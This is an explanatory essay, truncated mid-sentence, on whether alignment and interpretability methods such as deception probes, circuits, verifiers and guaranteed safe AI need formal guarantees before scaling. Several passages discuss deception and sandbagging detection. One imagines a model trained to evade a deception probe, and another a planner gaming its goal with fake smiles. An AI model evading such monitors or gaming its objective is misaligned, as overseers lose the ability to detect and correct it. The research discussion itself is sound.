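# Whether alignment and interpretability methods need formal guarantees before they are scaled up

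## The question and the kinds of guarantee

Alignment methods are techniques for getting an AI model to behave as its developers intend, and interpretability methods are techniques for examining what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Researchers trust most of these methods because of empirical validation, meaning that the methods worked on the models and tasks they were tested on. Few have a formal guarantee, which is a proof, from stated assumptions, of what a method or model will do. Developers still want to use the methods on larger models and for new purposes, and researchers disagree about whether a theory or a proof should come first.

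### Networks, probes and circuits

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes numbers that encode a text or an image, passes them through a series of layers, and produces numbers that encode an answer. The multipliers in that arithmetic are the network's weights, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the answers score well on a large body of data. The numbers each layer produces for a particular input are the network's activations. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own list of activations at every layer. Anyone who has the weights can read these numbers, but understanding what they mean is harder. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

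A language model first learns to predict the next token in large amounts of text. In training from human feedback, people then rate or compare the model's answers, and further training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers they preferred more likely. This is a standard way to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests and declines harmful ones.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as deception, from a model's activations. In the simplest version, training picks a list of weights $w$, and the probe gives a text of $n$ tokens the score

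$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$ at one chosen layer. Texts that score above a threshold raise a flag. Probes are cheap, since the model has already computed the activations. They find correlations, though, and Sharkey and colleagues caution that a model may make no use at all of the pattern that a probe has picked up.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders without first choosing a property to check. Many suspect that a layer of a network stores more concepts than it has activations, by spreading each concept over many activations and using few concepts at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a separate two-layer network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognise. The rewriting loses information. Sharkey and colleagues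 cite an experiment in which GPT-4, with activations rewritten using a dictionary of 16 million entries, predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. To test the claim, they overwrite the activations everywhere else, which is called patching, and check whether the circuit still gives the same answers as the full network. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the answers match.

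### What licenses the next use

Suppose a method worked on model A in setting S. Scaling it means using it on a larger model B, or in a setting T where nobody has tested it. What justifies either use? *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) raises this question for claims about mechanisms inside language models. Trott observes that other sciences reason from a sample to a population, but interpretability researchers have no clear idea of what a representative sample of language models would be.

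His own experiment suggests that the answer depends on which part of a claim one wants to apply to other models. He looked for attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine training runs of each of four small models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads formed at about the same point in training in all four models, after about a thousand steps, but their position in the network varied considerably more. A finding about when the heads form would therefore have generalized well among these models, and a finding about which layer they form in would have generalized less well.

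A method that works in one setting can fail in another, even on the same model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simple averaging probe missed 13.69% of the attacks in short prompts, but 99.13% when the attacks were inside very long prompts, mostly filled with code. A difference like this between the cases used to test a method and the cases that arise in use is called a distribution shift.

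Changing the model can also affect how well a method works, sometimes for the better. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for deceptive arguments did no better than chance on models of 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70 to 80% accuracy on models above 7 billion and more than 90% on the versions trained for reasoning. Tests on the small models alone would have given researchers reason to abandon the method.

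Suppose a laboratory trains a probe to flag deceptive answers from a small language model. It tests the probe on 3,000 transcripts in which the model answered deceptively, and the probe misses none of them. The laboratory then proposes using the probe on a much larger model. The probe's list of weights $w$ was fitted to the small model's activations, and the larger model's activations will generally have a different length and layout, so the laboratory has to fit new weights by the same procedure. The perfect test result was for the original probe, not the new one.

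Real deception probes have more mixed results. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on transcripts of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct role-playing deceptive scenarios. They then measured how often it scored a deceptive answer above an honest one in three other collections, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe reached 0.874 and 0.706 on two collections about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes they trained directly on those collections reached between 0.869 and 0.950. The activations therefore contained the needed information, but the original probe had learned something else from the role-playing data.

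### Four kinds of support

A claim that a method works may rest on trial results, an explanation, a bound that holds with a stated probability, or a worst-case proof. These are easy to confuse because all of them can come with impressive numbers.

Kramár and colleagues offer evidence from trials. After the failure on long prompts, they designed better probes and tested them on nine collections of harmless and harmful prompts. The probe they selected missed 3.03% of the attacks in long prompts, 8.58% of those in short prompts, and 42.46% of those that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. Each percentage applies to one collection of prompts and its labels, and the range from 3% to 42% suggests that the result for one collection is a poor guide to the result for another. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini.

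A theoretical justification is an explanation of why a method works that also predicts when it should fail. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen gives the example of the learning rate, which is the size of the adjustments that training makes to a network's weights. A poor choice can waste an expensive training run. The mathematics becomes much simpler as a network's layers become infinitely wide, and theorists have used this limit to predict how the best learning rate changes with the size of the model. A developer can then find the best rate for a small model and convert it for a large one. The prediction assumes that a wide but finite network behaves much like an infinitely wide one.

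Nguyen compares this with scaling laws, the power-law curves that relate a model's final training loss to its size, data and computing power. These also extrapolate to larger models, but people trust them because they have held over many orders of magnitude. A scaling law is an observed regularity, and it can support a forecast even if nobody knows why it holds.

A justification can be a few lines of arithmetic that show where a method should break, without a theorem. For example, the averaging probe's collapse on long prompts follows from its formula. An attack 100 tokens long contributes a tenth of the average in a 1,000-token prompt, but only one part in ten thousand in a million-token prompt, where the harmless tokens far outweigh it. Kramár and colleagues call this dilution, and for this reason some of their new probes use the highest-scoring token instead of an average.

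*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a bound that holds with a stated probability. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the name of a family of results in statistics.) A judge here is a language model that checks another model's responses for safety. The method measures the judge's errors on a sample of prompts and responses, then computes a ceiling on its average error over future cases. For any chosen $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the ceiling is valid with probability at least $1-\beta$ over the draw of the sample. With $\beta = 0.05$, the chance of drawing a sample that gives too low a ceiling is at most 5%.

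The guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same distribution as the sample. That distribution can include adversarial prompts and long conversations, but the mix of prompts must stay the same, as must the monitored model's weights, system prompt and method of choosing tokens. A developer who uses the same judge to monitor a larger model has changed the distribution and needs to redo the computation.

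Worst-case proofs do away with sampling. The user of a neural network verifier, a program that checks networks, supplies a network and a specification, the exact statement of the property to prove. The specification has an input part, which marks out a region of possible inputs, and an output part, which describes the outputs that count as unsafe. A successful proof establishes that no input in the region, out of infinitely many, leads to an unsafe output. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this to circuits in image-processing networks. They call a circuit $C$ of a network $G$ input-robust if

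$$\| f_C(z \mid \overline{C}=\alpha) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}.$$

Here $f_G(z)$ is the network's output on the input $z$, and $f_C(z \mid \overline{C}=\alpha)$ is the circuit's output when fixed values $\alpha$ replace the activations of everything outside it. The region $\mathcal{Z}$ consists of small neighbourhoods around chosen images, and $\delta$ is the largest disagreement the user will tolerate. The proof covers every input in $\mathcal{Z}$, but it gives no assurance about images outside that region, even those just outside it.

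A language model's answers are partly random, and a guarantee about them may itself hold only with some probability. Because the model chooses tokens partly at random, even a single prompt has some probability of drawing a harmful answer. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that computes upper and lower limits on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies a property. These limits hold with certainty, whereas the PAC-Bayes ceiling could be wrong if the sample was unlucky. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also bounds the probability of a harmful answer from a given model on one fixed prompt, so its bound does not cover a reworded prompt.

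### Guarantees for methods, certificates for models

A proof may concern a method or one particular model. Hadad and colleagues have results of both kinds. One of their algorithms starts from the whole network and tries to delete components one by one, keeping a deletion whenever the remaining circuit still passes a test of faithfulness. It repeats this until no single deletion passes. They prove that, for any model and any test of faithfulness, the procedure ends with a circuit that fails the test if any single component is removed. This is a guarantee about the method, so it holds for networks of any size.

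The theorem also guarantees little, because the user chooses the test. If the test compares circuit and network on a few dozen images, the theorem holds, but the circuit may still fail on the next image. The input-robustness property is far more informative, but establishing it requires running a verifier on a specific network, circuit and region. The resulting certificate covers only that combination. If a developer retrains the network or replaces it with a larger one, the certificate no longer applies, and someone must compute another, if that is still feasible.

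*Certified Circuits* (2026) combines the two kinds of guarantee. Its procedure works with any existing algorithm for finding circuits, but each certificate applies to one circuit and one dataset. The procedure uses randomized smoothing, which runs the algorithm on many randomly altered versions of the dataset and chooses components based on what the algorithm most often returns. That choice provably stays the same under a limited number of edits to the data. The certificate covers only stability, so a circuit that survives every permitted edit could still be a poor match for the network.

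For the deception probe, a guarantee about the method would be a theorem that the training recipe produces probes with a low miss rate on every model in a class that includes the larger model. A certificate would bound the miss rate of one fitted probe on one model, for a stated distribution of transcripts. The laboratory has a test record from the small model, which by itself is empirical validation.

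### Reliable performance without understanding

A test record can still be very valuable. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, divides rigor in AI into three kinds. Conceptual rigor is clarity about what the terms mean. Epistemic rigor is scientific understanding, which he judges by whether results can be reproduced, predicted from theory and explained. Operational rigor is reliable performance in use, which engineers achieve through testing, monitoring and safeguards.

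Understanding and good performance do not always go together. Early AI programs that manipulated explicit symbols by rule were easy to follow step by step but performed badly outside carefully restricted problems. Deep learning systems perform well on a wider range of problems but are hard to follow. In aeronautics, engineers test machines whose behaviour established theory already constrains, while in medicine, doctors get dependable results from treatments that they only partly understand. Nguyen thinks AI relies even less on understanding than medicine does, because existing theory often neither constrains nor predicts how the systems fail, so operational rigor "substitutes" for understanding. However, operational rigor can miss a system that succeeds for the wrong reason. He mentions image classifiers that recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, a flaw that a test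 set made up only of pastures would not have exposed.

Nguyen thinks that alignment needs conceptual and epistemic rigor more than other parts of AI do, a claim that belongs to a wider dispute over whether proof must come first. Conceptual rigor is already difficult for the deception probe, because it is hard to decide what counts as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in somebody to achieve something. A stick insect fools predators without trying to, so its disguise isn't strategic deception. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice is probably executing a reflex, and a model that plays a liar in a story may simply be following instructions. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack the examples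 they need, which are ones they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest. Whoever labelled the laboratory's 3,000 transcripts had to decide how to classify such cases, and the probe's perfect score measures its agreement with those decisions.

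## Arguments for and against requiring proof first

In August 2019, a contributor to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment researchers, asked whether anyone believed that powerful AI needs "proof-level guarantees" before people build it. The *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical work on alignment, pointed readers to the exchange. The contributor thought that people who talk about needing such guarantees could be making a normative claim or an empirical one. The normative claim is that building powerful AI without them would be irresponsible, since AI could cause human extinction. The empirical claim is that running a powerful AI system without something like a proof that it will be beneficial makes catastrophe nearly inevitable.

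The contributor was unsure about the normative claim and rejected the empirical one. Some people who had agreed with the empirical claim in conversation turned out, after more discussion, to hold the normative one instead. Someone who gives an unproven system a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe should reject the empirical claim, but may well accept the normative one, since 5% is a large risk to impose on everyone. Evidence about how AI systems behave isn't enough to settle the normative claim, which also depends on how much harm delay would do. For example, powerful AI might reduce other risks of extinction.

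It was also unclear what anyone would prove. One participant had searched for a serious proposal to formalize "running this AI system will be beneficial" and had not found one. The nearest thing was a 2012 remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, about a much narrower property, whether an AI keeps its goals when it rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky thought that proving this would not make the AI safe, but that trying to get by with no proofs at all guaranteed doom. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, later argued that AI developers would probably solve the self-rewriting problem on the way to human-level AI anyway.

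### The argument from irreversible failure

Nobody in the exchange set out the whole case for proof step by step, but it comes to roughly this:

1. A single failure of a sufficiently powerful AI system could be catastrophic and impossible to undo.
2. Results from weaker systems do not tell us how a much more capable system will behave, unless some theory connects the two.
3. A system that optimises strongly for a goal will find gaps between that goal and what people wanted, including gaps that tests missed.
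4. Only a proof, or something close to one, can rule out those gaps.
5. So nobody should build such a system without one.

The first premise sets the standard of evidence. One participant held that a rough argument for danger is enough reason to leave a system switched off, but that the argument for switching it on has to be strong and should rest on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true.

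The usual answer is that smaller failures will come first and people will learn from them. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at UC Berkeley, held this view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from the same month, he made an extremely rough guess of 90% that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people who prioritise the long-term future. His main reason, summarized in his *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, was that researchers will see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build unaligned AI. He expected opponents to object that machine learning researchers might not really solve the problems, and might instead apply a "bandaid" that stops working on larger models.

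The fatal problem also might not appear in a smaller form first. A system could pursue a goal that matches its developers' wishes quite well while it is weak, and depart from them only when it becomes capable enough to find shortcuts. A defender of early warnings replied that a system that works against people must at some point have learned that doing so is to its advantage, and that researchers could notice this. The defender conceded that this argument could not support more than 99% confidence, which is a large concession if the normative claim is right. Shah's 90% forecast also leaves about a 10% chance of extinction, so someone could accept it and still think that the developers should not go ahead.

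### Extrapolating from weaker systems

In its technical research agenda, which a participant quoted in the 2019 exchange, MIRI states the second premise directly. It argues that when the stakes are this high, extensive testing is insufficient, even combined with an intuition that the system will keep working outside the test environment. MIRI asks for an understanding of exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve and why this particular system should solve it. The UK's AI Security Institute raised a similar worry more recently in *Learning Theory*, a research agenda on how training shapes what a model does in new situations. A model can do well on the measure used in training and still act unsafely elsewhere, for instance because the inputs have changed, an adversary has found the worst possible prompt, or human oversight has failed.

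In a 2019 debate about whether other engineers wait for a theory before building, one side pointed to wind tunnels and crash tests as evidence that they rely on expensive testing. The other side replied that engineers begin with an understanding of what they are building, and use tests to catch simple mistakes or a phenomenon they overlooked. Safety factors, for example, depend on this understanding. An engineer who is unsure about a load can make the beam twice as strong as the calculation requires, but nobody knows which number to double for an AI system.

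This reply seems right about beams, but it supports less than the fourth premise requires. An engineer has a theory of how beams bend, and the theory says which way to err. That is what the second premise asks for as well, some account of why results on a small model should carry over. The account need not be a proof about the finished structure. (There are also many cases in which mathematicians and engineers used a method successfully for years before anyone could justify it.)

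Another answer to the second premise is that people are often confident without either a proof or a long series of failures. A traveller can be nearly certain of boarding a flight without a proof. A participant who was sympathetic to proof agreed, but added that we don't know what makes this kind of confidence reliable, so we can't say whether it would still be reliable for systems far more capable than us. People who disagree about advanced AI may simply start with different opinions about how far to trust informal reasoning.

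### Goodhart's law

The third premise is a version of Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart. The usual statement is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A little statistics shows how this happens, and also that it isn't always serious. Let $V$ be the true value of an option, and let $U = V + E$ be the score that an imperfect measure gives it, where $E$ is the error. If $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, then

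$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, u .$$

If true values and errors have equal variances, an option that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. The score overstates the value, but picking the option with the highest score is still a good policy. It stops being a good policy if very large errors are much more common than very large true values. The top scores then come almost entirely from errors, and as the search widens, the expected true value of the chosen option falls back towards the average. The argument for requiring proof depends on something like this second case, or on a case in which the system produces the errors itself.

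One participant described such a case, in which developers train a neural network to recognise smiling faces and make its output the goal of a very powerful planner. In the laboratory, the planner can do no better than make the scientists smile at its camera, so it passes every test. Once it has more options, it can score much higher by filling the world with cameras pointed at pictures of smiley faces. For the same reason, a deception probe might test well on a model that wasn't trained against it, but if a laboratory then trained a model to get low scores from the probe, that model might give deceptive answers the probe can't detect.

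In a post, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar of DeepMind classified specification problems in AI as variants of Goodhart's law. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* connects strong optimisation with the demand for proof. It argues that if AI agents push very hard towards their goals, the outcomes may be so extreme that ordinary arguments for safety stop working, and proof-level guarantees become more important. The review also notes that this argument depends on the kind of AI, since a collection of specialised services, each competent at a narrow set of tasks, might not push towards any single goal in this way.

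However, Goodhart's law applies to proofs too. A proof shows that a system meets its specification, but the specification can still differ from what people want, and a system that searches hard enough for ways to satisfy it may find one that people don't want. One participant pointed out that formalizing "beneficial" would itself be an informal process full of errors, and that the only way to become confident in the result would be for many competent people to look for flaws and find none. That review is a kind of test, though a specification is a smaller thing to inspect than a whole AI system. But the proof may be hard to find, and developers may have to accept designs that perform worse in order to get one.

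### Proof as a sign of understanding

The most interesting defence of the fourth premise came from a participant who accepted the empirical claim and regarded proofs mainly as evidence of understanding. A proof that a sorting program always returns a sorted list relies on an insight about what it means for a list to be sorted, rather than a check of every possible list. Often the same insight went into the program. On this view, we lack a similar insight into what it means for an AI to be aligned. Once someone has it, a team of experts could write the proofs in a year or two. If they can't, they don't understand the system well enough to predict whether it is safe.

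The reply was that "deceptive", unlike "sorted", may not have a precise definition. Someone who reads the conversations between Bob and Alice can often tell whether Bob is manipulating her, but a proof that Bob will never manipulate anybody has to cover every possible conversation, including the borderline ones. If notions such as deception are clear only in extreme cases, tests can find those cases, but there is no exact statement to prove. Whether a precise definition exists may be the deepest disagreement in the exchange. Examples for a deception detector are hard to label, which gives some support to the people who doubt that there is one, though it could also mean that nobody has found it yet.

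The last objection was practical. A participant thought it overwhelmingly likely that somebody will deploy human-level AI with less than the desired confidence, whatever alignment researchers say. If so, the normative claim would matter a lot to someone who controlled the decision, but much less to a researcher choosing what to work on. This doesn't refute the claim, because a decision can be both predictable and reckless. But it gives researchers a reason to value methods that provide some assurance soon, even if those methods could never provide enough.

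### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out the most developed version of the demand for proof. It uses "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that share a design. A powerful AI system proposes an output, which goes through only if a separate process can show that it is acceptable. The design needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

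The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. It has to handle ordinary probabilities, such as the chance that a part fails, and also cases in which nobody can responsibly name a probability. One way to do this is to work with a whole set of models $\mathcal{M}$. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier then produces a proof that other people can check. If $\pi$ is the AI's proposed behaviour and $T$ is the end of the period in question, one can write a typical guarantee as

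$$P_m(\text{the specification fails before } T \mid \pi) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } m \in \mathcal{M}.$$

A larger set $\mathcal{M}$ of models makes the guarantee more trustworthy, because the real world is more likely to behave like one of them. It also makes the guarantee harder to obtain, because the behaviour has to be safe in every model.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows guarantees that fall short of certainty. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the position paper's co-authors, describes weaker kinds of proof. A verifier might show that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that there is at most a 1% chance that a component gets hotter than 15°C. Or it might run a computation whose estimate of the risk provably approaches a correct bound with more computing time. This last guarantee is weaker because nobody can be sure how close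 the estimate is when the computation stops.

The guarantee may also cover only a short period. In a black-box simplex architecture, an advanced controller runs alongside a simpler one that developers trust. The verifier has to prove that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety after the advanced controller's next step, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. Looking about two steps ahead is enough. This makes the mathematics manageable, and it suits a vehicle or a power plant, which has a safe state to return to. It's less clear what the safe state would be for an AI that advises millions of people.

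### The gap between the model and the world

Critics have focused on the world model and the specification. The defence names Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as the most substantive critiques. Dickson objects that any proof will be about a simplified and uncertain representation of the world, and would need detailed data about the world's starting state. His example is the Perseverance lander. Engineers could guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but nobody proved that it would land safely on Mars, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

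A reader of Dickson's essay added an example that involves only software. Programmers can prove that a program has no buffer overflows (a common security hole), or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet through a series of innocent-looking operations, they would need a specification that describes all the ways other systems can break. Similarly, proving that a piece of synthetic DNA is safe would require describing all the ways it could harm human biology.

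Defenders answer that the world model can leave things out as long as all its predictions are true. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature or having complete data about the starting state. Logicians call such a model sound but incomplete. Defenders also recommend a runtime monitor, which compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches control to a cautious backup when they differ. They cite a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was hard to model, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which worked well enough for the robot to beat most human players. As defenders admit, that approximation had no certified limit on its error, so the robot is evidence that simulations can be useful, but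 not yet that they can be sound.

In the discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic argued that soundness, or caution in the model, helps little because most of the difficulty lies in predicting the world well at all. Suppose an AI writes code and the verifier must block any code that exploits an unknown security flaw. The verifier would have to block all code unless its model could recognize such exploits, and a model that could do so would probably need nearly as much intelligence as the AI that wrote the code. This objection is stronger than the complaint that models are imperfect, because it explains why a model cautious enough to be trusted might block too much to be useful. A monitor that hands control to a backup helps only if the harm is slow enough for the backup to step in.

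Steve Omohundro, who has written about provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, gave Dickson a different reply. He accepted that no procedure can verify every possible program, but said that engineers can design their systems so that verification is possible. He also thinks that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience, which gives formal models of the physical world a firm foundation. Another reader doubted that this would help, because physicists get from particles to materials using approximations chosen by looking at experiments. Even with a complete theory of particles, the reader argued, someone who had never seen water freeze could not work out how it freezes under pressure. But Omohundro wants software without security holes, cryptography that doesn't leak its keys, and hardware that puts hard limits on the computing power available to an AI, which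 is a narrower aim than proving that a human-like AI will behave well.

The case for proof is good for targets of that kind, because the property is exact and engineers control most of the system. For an AI that acts freely in the world, guaranteed safe AI moves much of the uncertainty from the AI to the world model, and people still have to check by observation whether $\mathcal{M}$ covers the real world. Its defenders accept that the guarantees depend on assumptions, but say that every approach to safety has them and that theirs are at least written down for others to examine. They claim only that the approach deserves serious investment and that researchers should use it alongside current methods.

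### Theory without proof, and results without theory

Many researchers want something between test results and a proof about the finished system. One participant in the 2019 exchange hoped for a mathematical theory of AI and a model of the particular AI within which its safety could be proved. Experiments, neuroscience and physics would supply or check the model's assumptions. Ideally the theorem would apply to the actual code, but a looser match might be adequate. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on a theory of learning agents, argues in Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI* that this sort of theoretical work is necessary for AI to be safe and reliable at scale.

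A commenter on *Why Theorems?*, an essay defending theorems in alignment, would relax the standard further and be comfortable switching on an AI that is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. (The conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, but mathematicians have found no exception.) The commenter also says that alignment researchers don't yet know which theorems they want, and that stating the right one is likely to be harder than proving it. If so, developers could currently comply with a rule against scaling without proof by proving something irrelevant.

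Others would proceed without a general theory for now. In a post on its alignment science blog, Anthropic proposes many largely independent lines of defence to catch and correct early signs of misalignment. These would include interpretability audits, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring soon after release. Anthropic expects this to remove almost all of the risk of unknowingly giving misaligned agents of roughly human-expert ability the means to cause severe harm, even without further breakthroughs. That is a strong claim, and it depends heavily on the defences being largely independent. Ten checks that each miss one bad model in ten would together miss one in ten billion if their errors were unrelated, but they would be no better than one check if they all missed the same models. The claim is also limited to systems around human level, which avoids the hardest version of the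 extrapolation problem.

Interpretability researchers have had a similar dispute. In late 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a "pragmatic" approach. They had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and proposed working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on tasks where success can be checked. A researcher taking this approach would use a simple probe instead of a sparse autoencoder if the probe worked better. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended keeping the ambitious goal of fully understanding how networks work, and pointed to progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits.

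The pragmatic approach is a good response to researchers who produce attractive explanations that nobody can use, but its second premise is weak. A task has checkable results only if somebody already knows the right answers, and people worry most about cases where nobody does. Full understanding would help in those cases, because an explanation of how a model produces its answers might also let researchers predict what it will do with new inputs. But if an ambitious programme never reaches full understanding, people will judge it by its partial results too, so in practice the two camps need many of the same tests.

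### When AI systems write the proofs

Much of the resistance to formal methods has been about how long experts take to prove things about software. Engineers usually attempt such proofs only when the stakes are high. In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro predicted that this would change. He reported that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, using tools such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. He noted that many AI provers were already training on Lean's library of mathematics and rapidly getting better at writing Lean proofs. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, is building on the same trend. Its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* describes an open-source toolkit with which large numbers of AI agents would produce formally verified software and designs.

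People can accept a machine-checked proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Even an untrusted AI could submit a design with a proof that the design meets a specification, and a small, trusted program could then check the proof. Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one. This weakens the objection that proof takes too much work, at least for properties that engineers can already state.

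Making proofs easier to produce does much less to answer the objection about specifications. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't confirm that the theorem captures what anyone meant by "safe", or that the assumptions are true of a real network or a real city. The first research question in ARIA's plan for the toolkit includes how to extend the range of systems that people can model formally and write safety specifications for. Easier proofs could help with that work, since a team could try out a specification, see what strange designs satisfy it, and revise it several times in a week. They could also make a bad specification more dangerous, because an AI that is very good at finding designs with valid proofs will also be good at finding designs that meet the specification in ways the team never considered.

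## Mathematical methods used before they were proved

Mathematicians have often used a method for decades before anyone could prove that it worked. Once they had a proof, they could compare it with their earlier results. Famous examples include calculus, Dirichlet's principle, Heaviside's operational calculus and Italian algebraic geometry. We can't infer from famous examples how often unproved methods turn out well, but the outcome of the comparison varied widely across these four.

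### Calculus and the vanishing increment

In the late seventeenth century, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed general methods for finding how fast one quantity changes as another does. Suppose a square has sides of length $x$, and so an area of $x^2$. If each side grows by a small amount $o$, the area grows by $2xo+o^2$, and the growth in area per unit of growth in the side is

$$\frac{(x+o)^2-x^2}{o}=2x+o .$$

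Now let the increment $o$ vanish. What remains, $2x$, is the rate of change.

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley, in *The Analyst* (1734), objected to the last step. The calculation has to treat $o$ as nonzero at first, because otherwise it would divide zero by zero, but it then drops $o$ as if it were zero. Berkeley argued that anyone who withdraws an assumption must also give up whatever they derived from it. He wrote that he had "no Controversy about your Conclusions", only about how mathematicians reached them. He also thought that people who would rather compute than think could easily mistake a useful rule for a certain truth.

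Berkeley argued that calculus reached correct conclusions because it made two errors that cancelled. He worked this out for the parabola $y^2=px$. Suppose $x$ increases by $dx$ and the curve rises by $dy$. The exact relation is $2y\,dy+dy^2=p\,dx$, but the rules of calculus drop $dy^2$, which makes $dy$ too large by $dy^2/2y$. The method also treats the tangent as if it rose by the same amount as the curve, when it rises slightly more. Berkeley showed that the extra rise is exactly $dy^2/2y$, but to do this he needed a theorem about parabolas from the Greek geometer Apollonius. Someone working with an unfamiliar curve would have had no such theorem, and so no assurance that the errors would cancel.

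The answer that most mathematicians eventually accepted uses limits, which Augustin-Louis Cauchy and then Karl Weierstrass developed in the nineteenth century. In the modern version, $L$ is the derivative of $f$ at $x$ if for every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that

$$\left|\frac{f(x+h)-f(x)}{h}-L\right|<\varepsilon \quad\text{whenever } 0<|h|<\delta .$$

For $x^2$ the quotient is $2x+h$, which differs from $2x$ by $|h|$, so $\delta=\varepsilon$ works. The increment $h$ is never zero, so we can divide by it, and we don't have to set it to zero afterwards. The definition confirmed the familiar rules and made clear where they don't apply. For $|x|$ at 0, the quotient is 1 when $h$ is positive and $-1$ when $h$ is negative, so the function has no derivative there.

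Leibniz's followers calculated with infinitely small quantities called infinitesimals. According to *Who Gave you the Cauchy-Weierstrass Tale?* (2011), Cauchy used them more and more from about 1821 and insisted that they were fundamental. He often gets credit for driving them out, but it was Weierstrass's approach that made them unnecessary. In 1908 the German mathematician Felix Klein wrote that progress with infinitesimals might still be possible, but that nobody had achieved anything positive (quoted in Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues, *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms*, 2017).

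About half a century later, Abraham Robinson succeeded by constructing a number system that contains all the real numbers along with nonzero numbers smaller in magnitude than every positive real. The old calculation works in this system almost line by line. The increment $o$ stays nonzero throughout, the quotient is $2x+o$, and the last step rounds this to the nearest real number, which is $2x$. Calculus therefore has two rigorous foundations that give the same results, and Berkeley's objection to the original argument was correct.

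### Cauchy's theorem on sums

At least one theorem from this period needed more than a new foundation. In his 1821 textbook, Cauchy claimed that if the terms of a convergent series are continuous functions, meaning roughly that their graphs have no jumps, then the sum is continuous too. This is true for any finite number of terms. But in 1826 the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel pointed out that the theorem "suffers exceptions", as *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) recounts. A close relative of his counterexample is

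$$s(x)=\sin x+\tfrac12\sin 2x+\tfrac13\sin 3x+\cdots$$

Every term of the series is a smooth wave, but the sum jumps at $x=0$. For $x$ strictly between 0 and $2\pi$, the sum is $(\pi-x)/2$, which approaches $\pi/2$, about 1.57, as $x$ falls towards 0. At $x=0$ every term is zero, so the sum is zero.

To find the mistake, write $s_n$ for the sum of the first $n$ terms and $r_n$ for the remainder. Then

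$$|s(x+h)-s(x)|\le |r_n(x+h)|+|s_n(x+h)-s_n(x)|+|r_n(x)| .$$

The middle part is small when $h$ is small, since $s_n$ has finitely many continuous terms. The remainders have to be small as well, and the same $n$ has to work at $x$ and at all the points close to it. For the sine series, no $n$ does. Cauchy himself later examined the remainder at the point $x=1/n$, where for large $n$ it is

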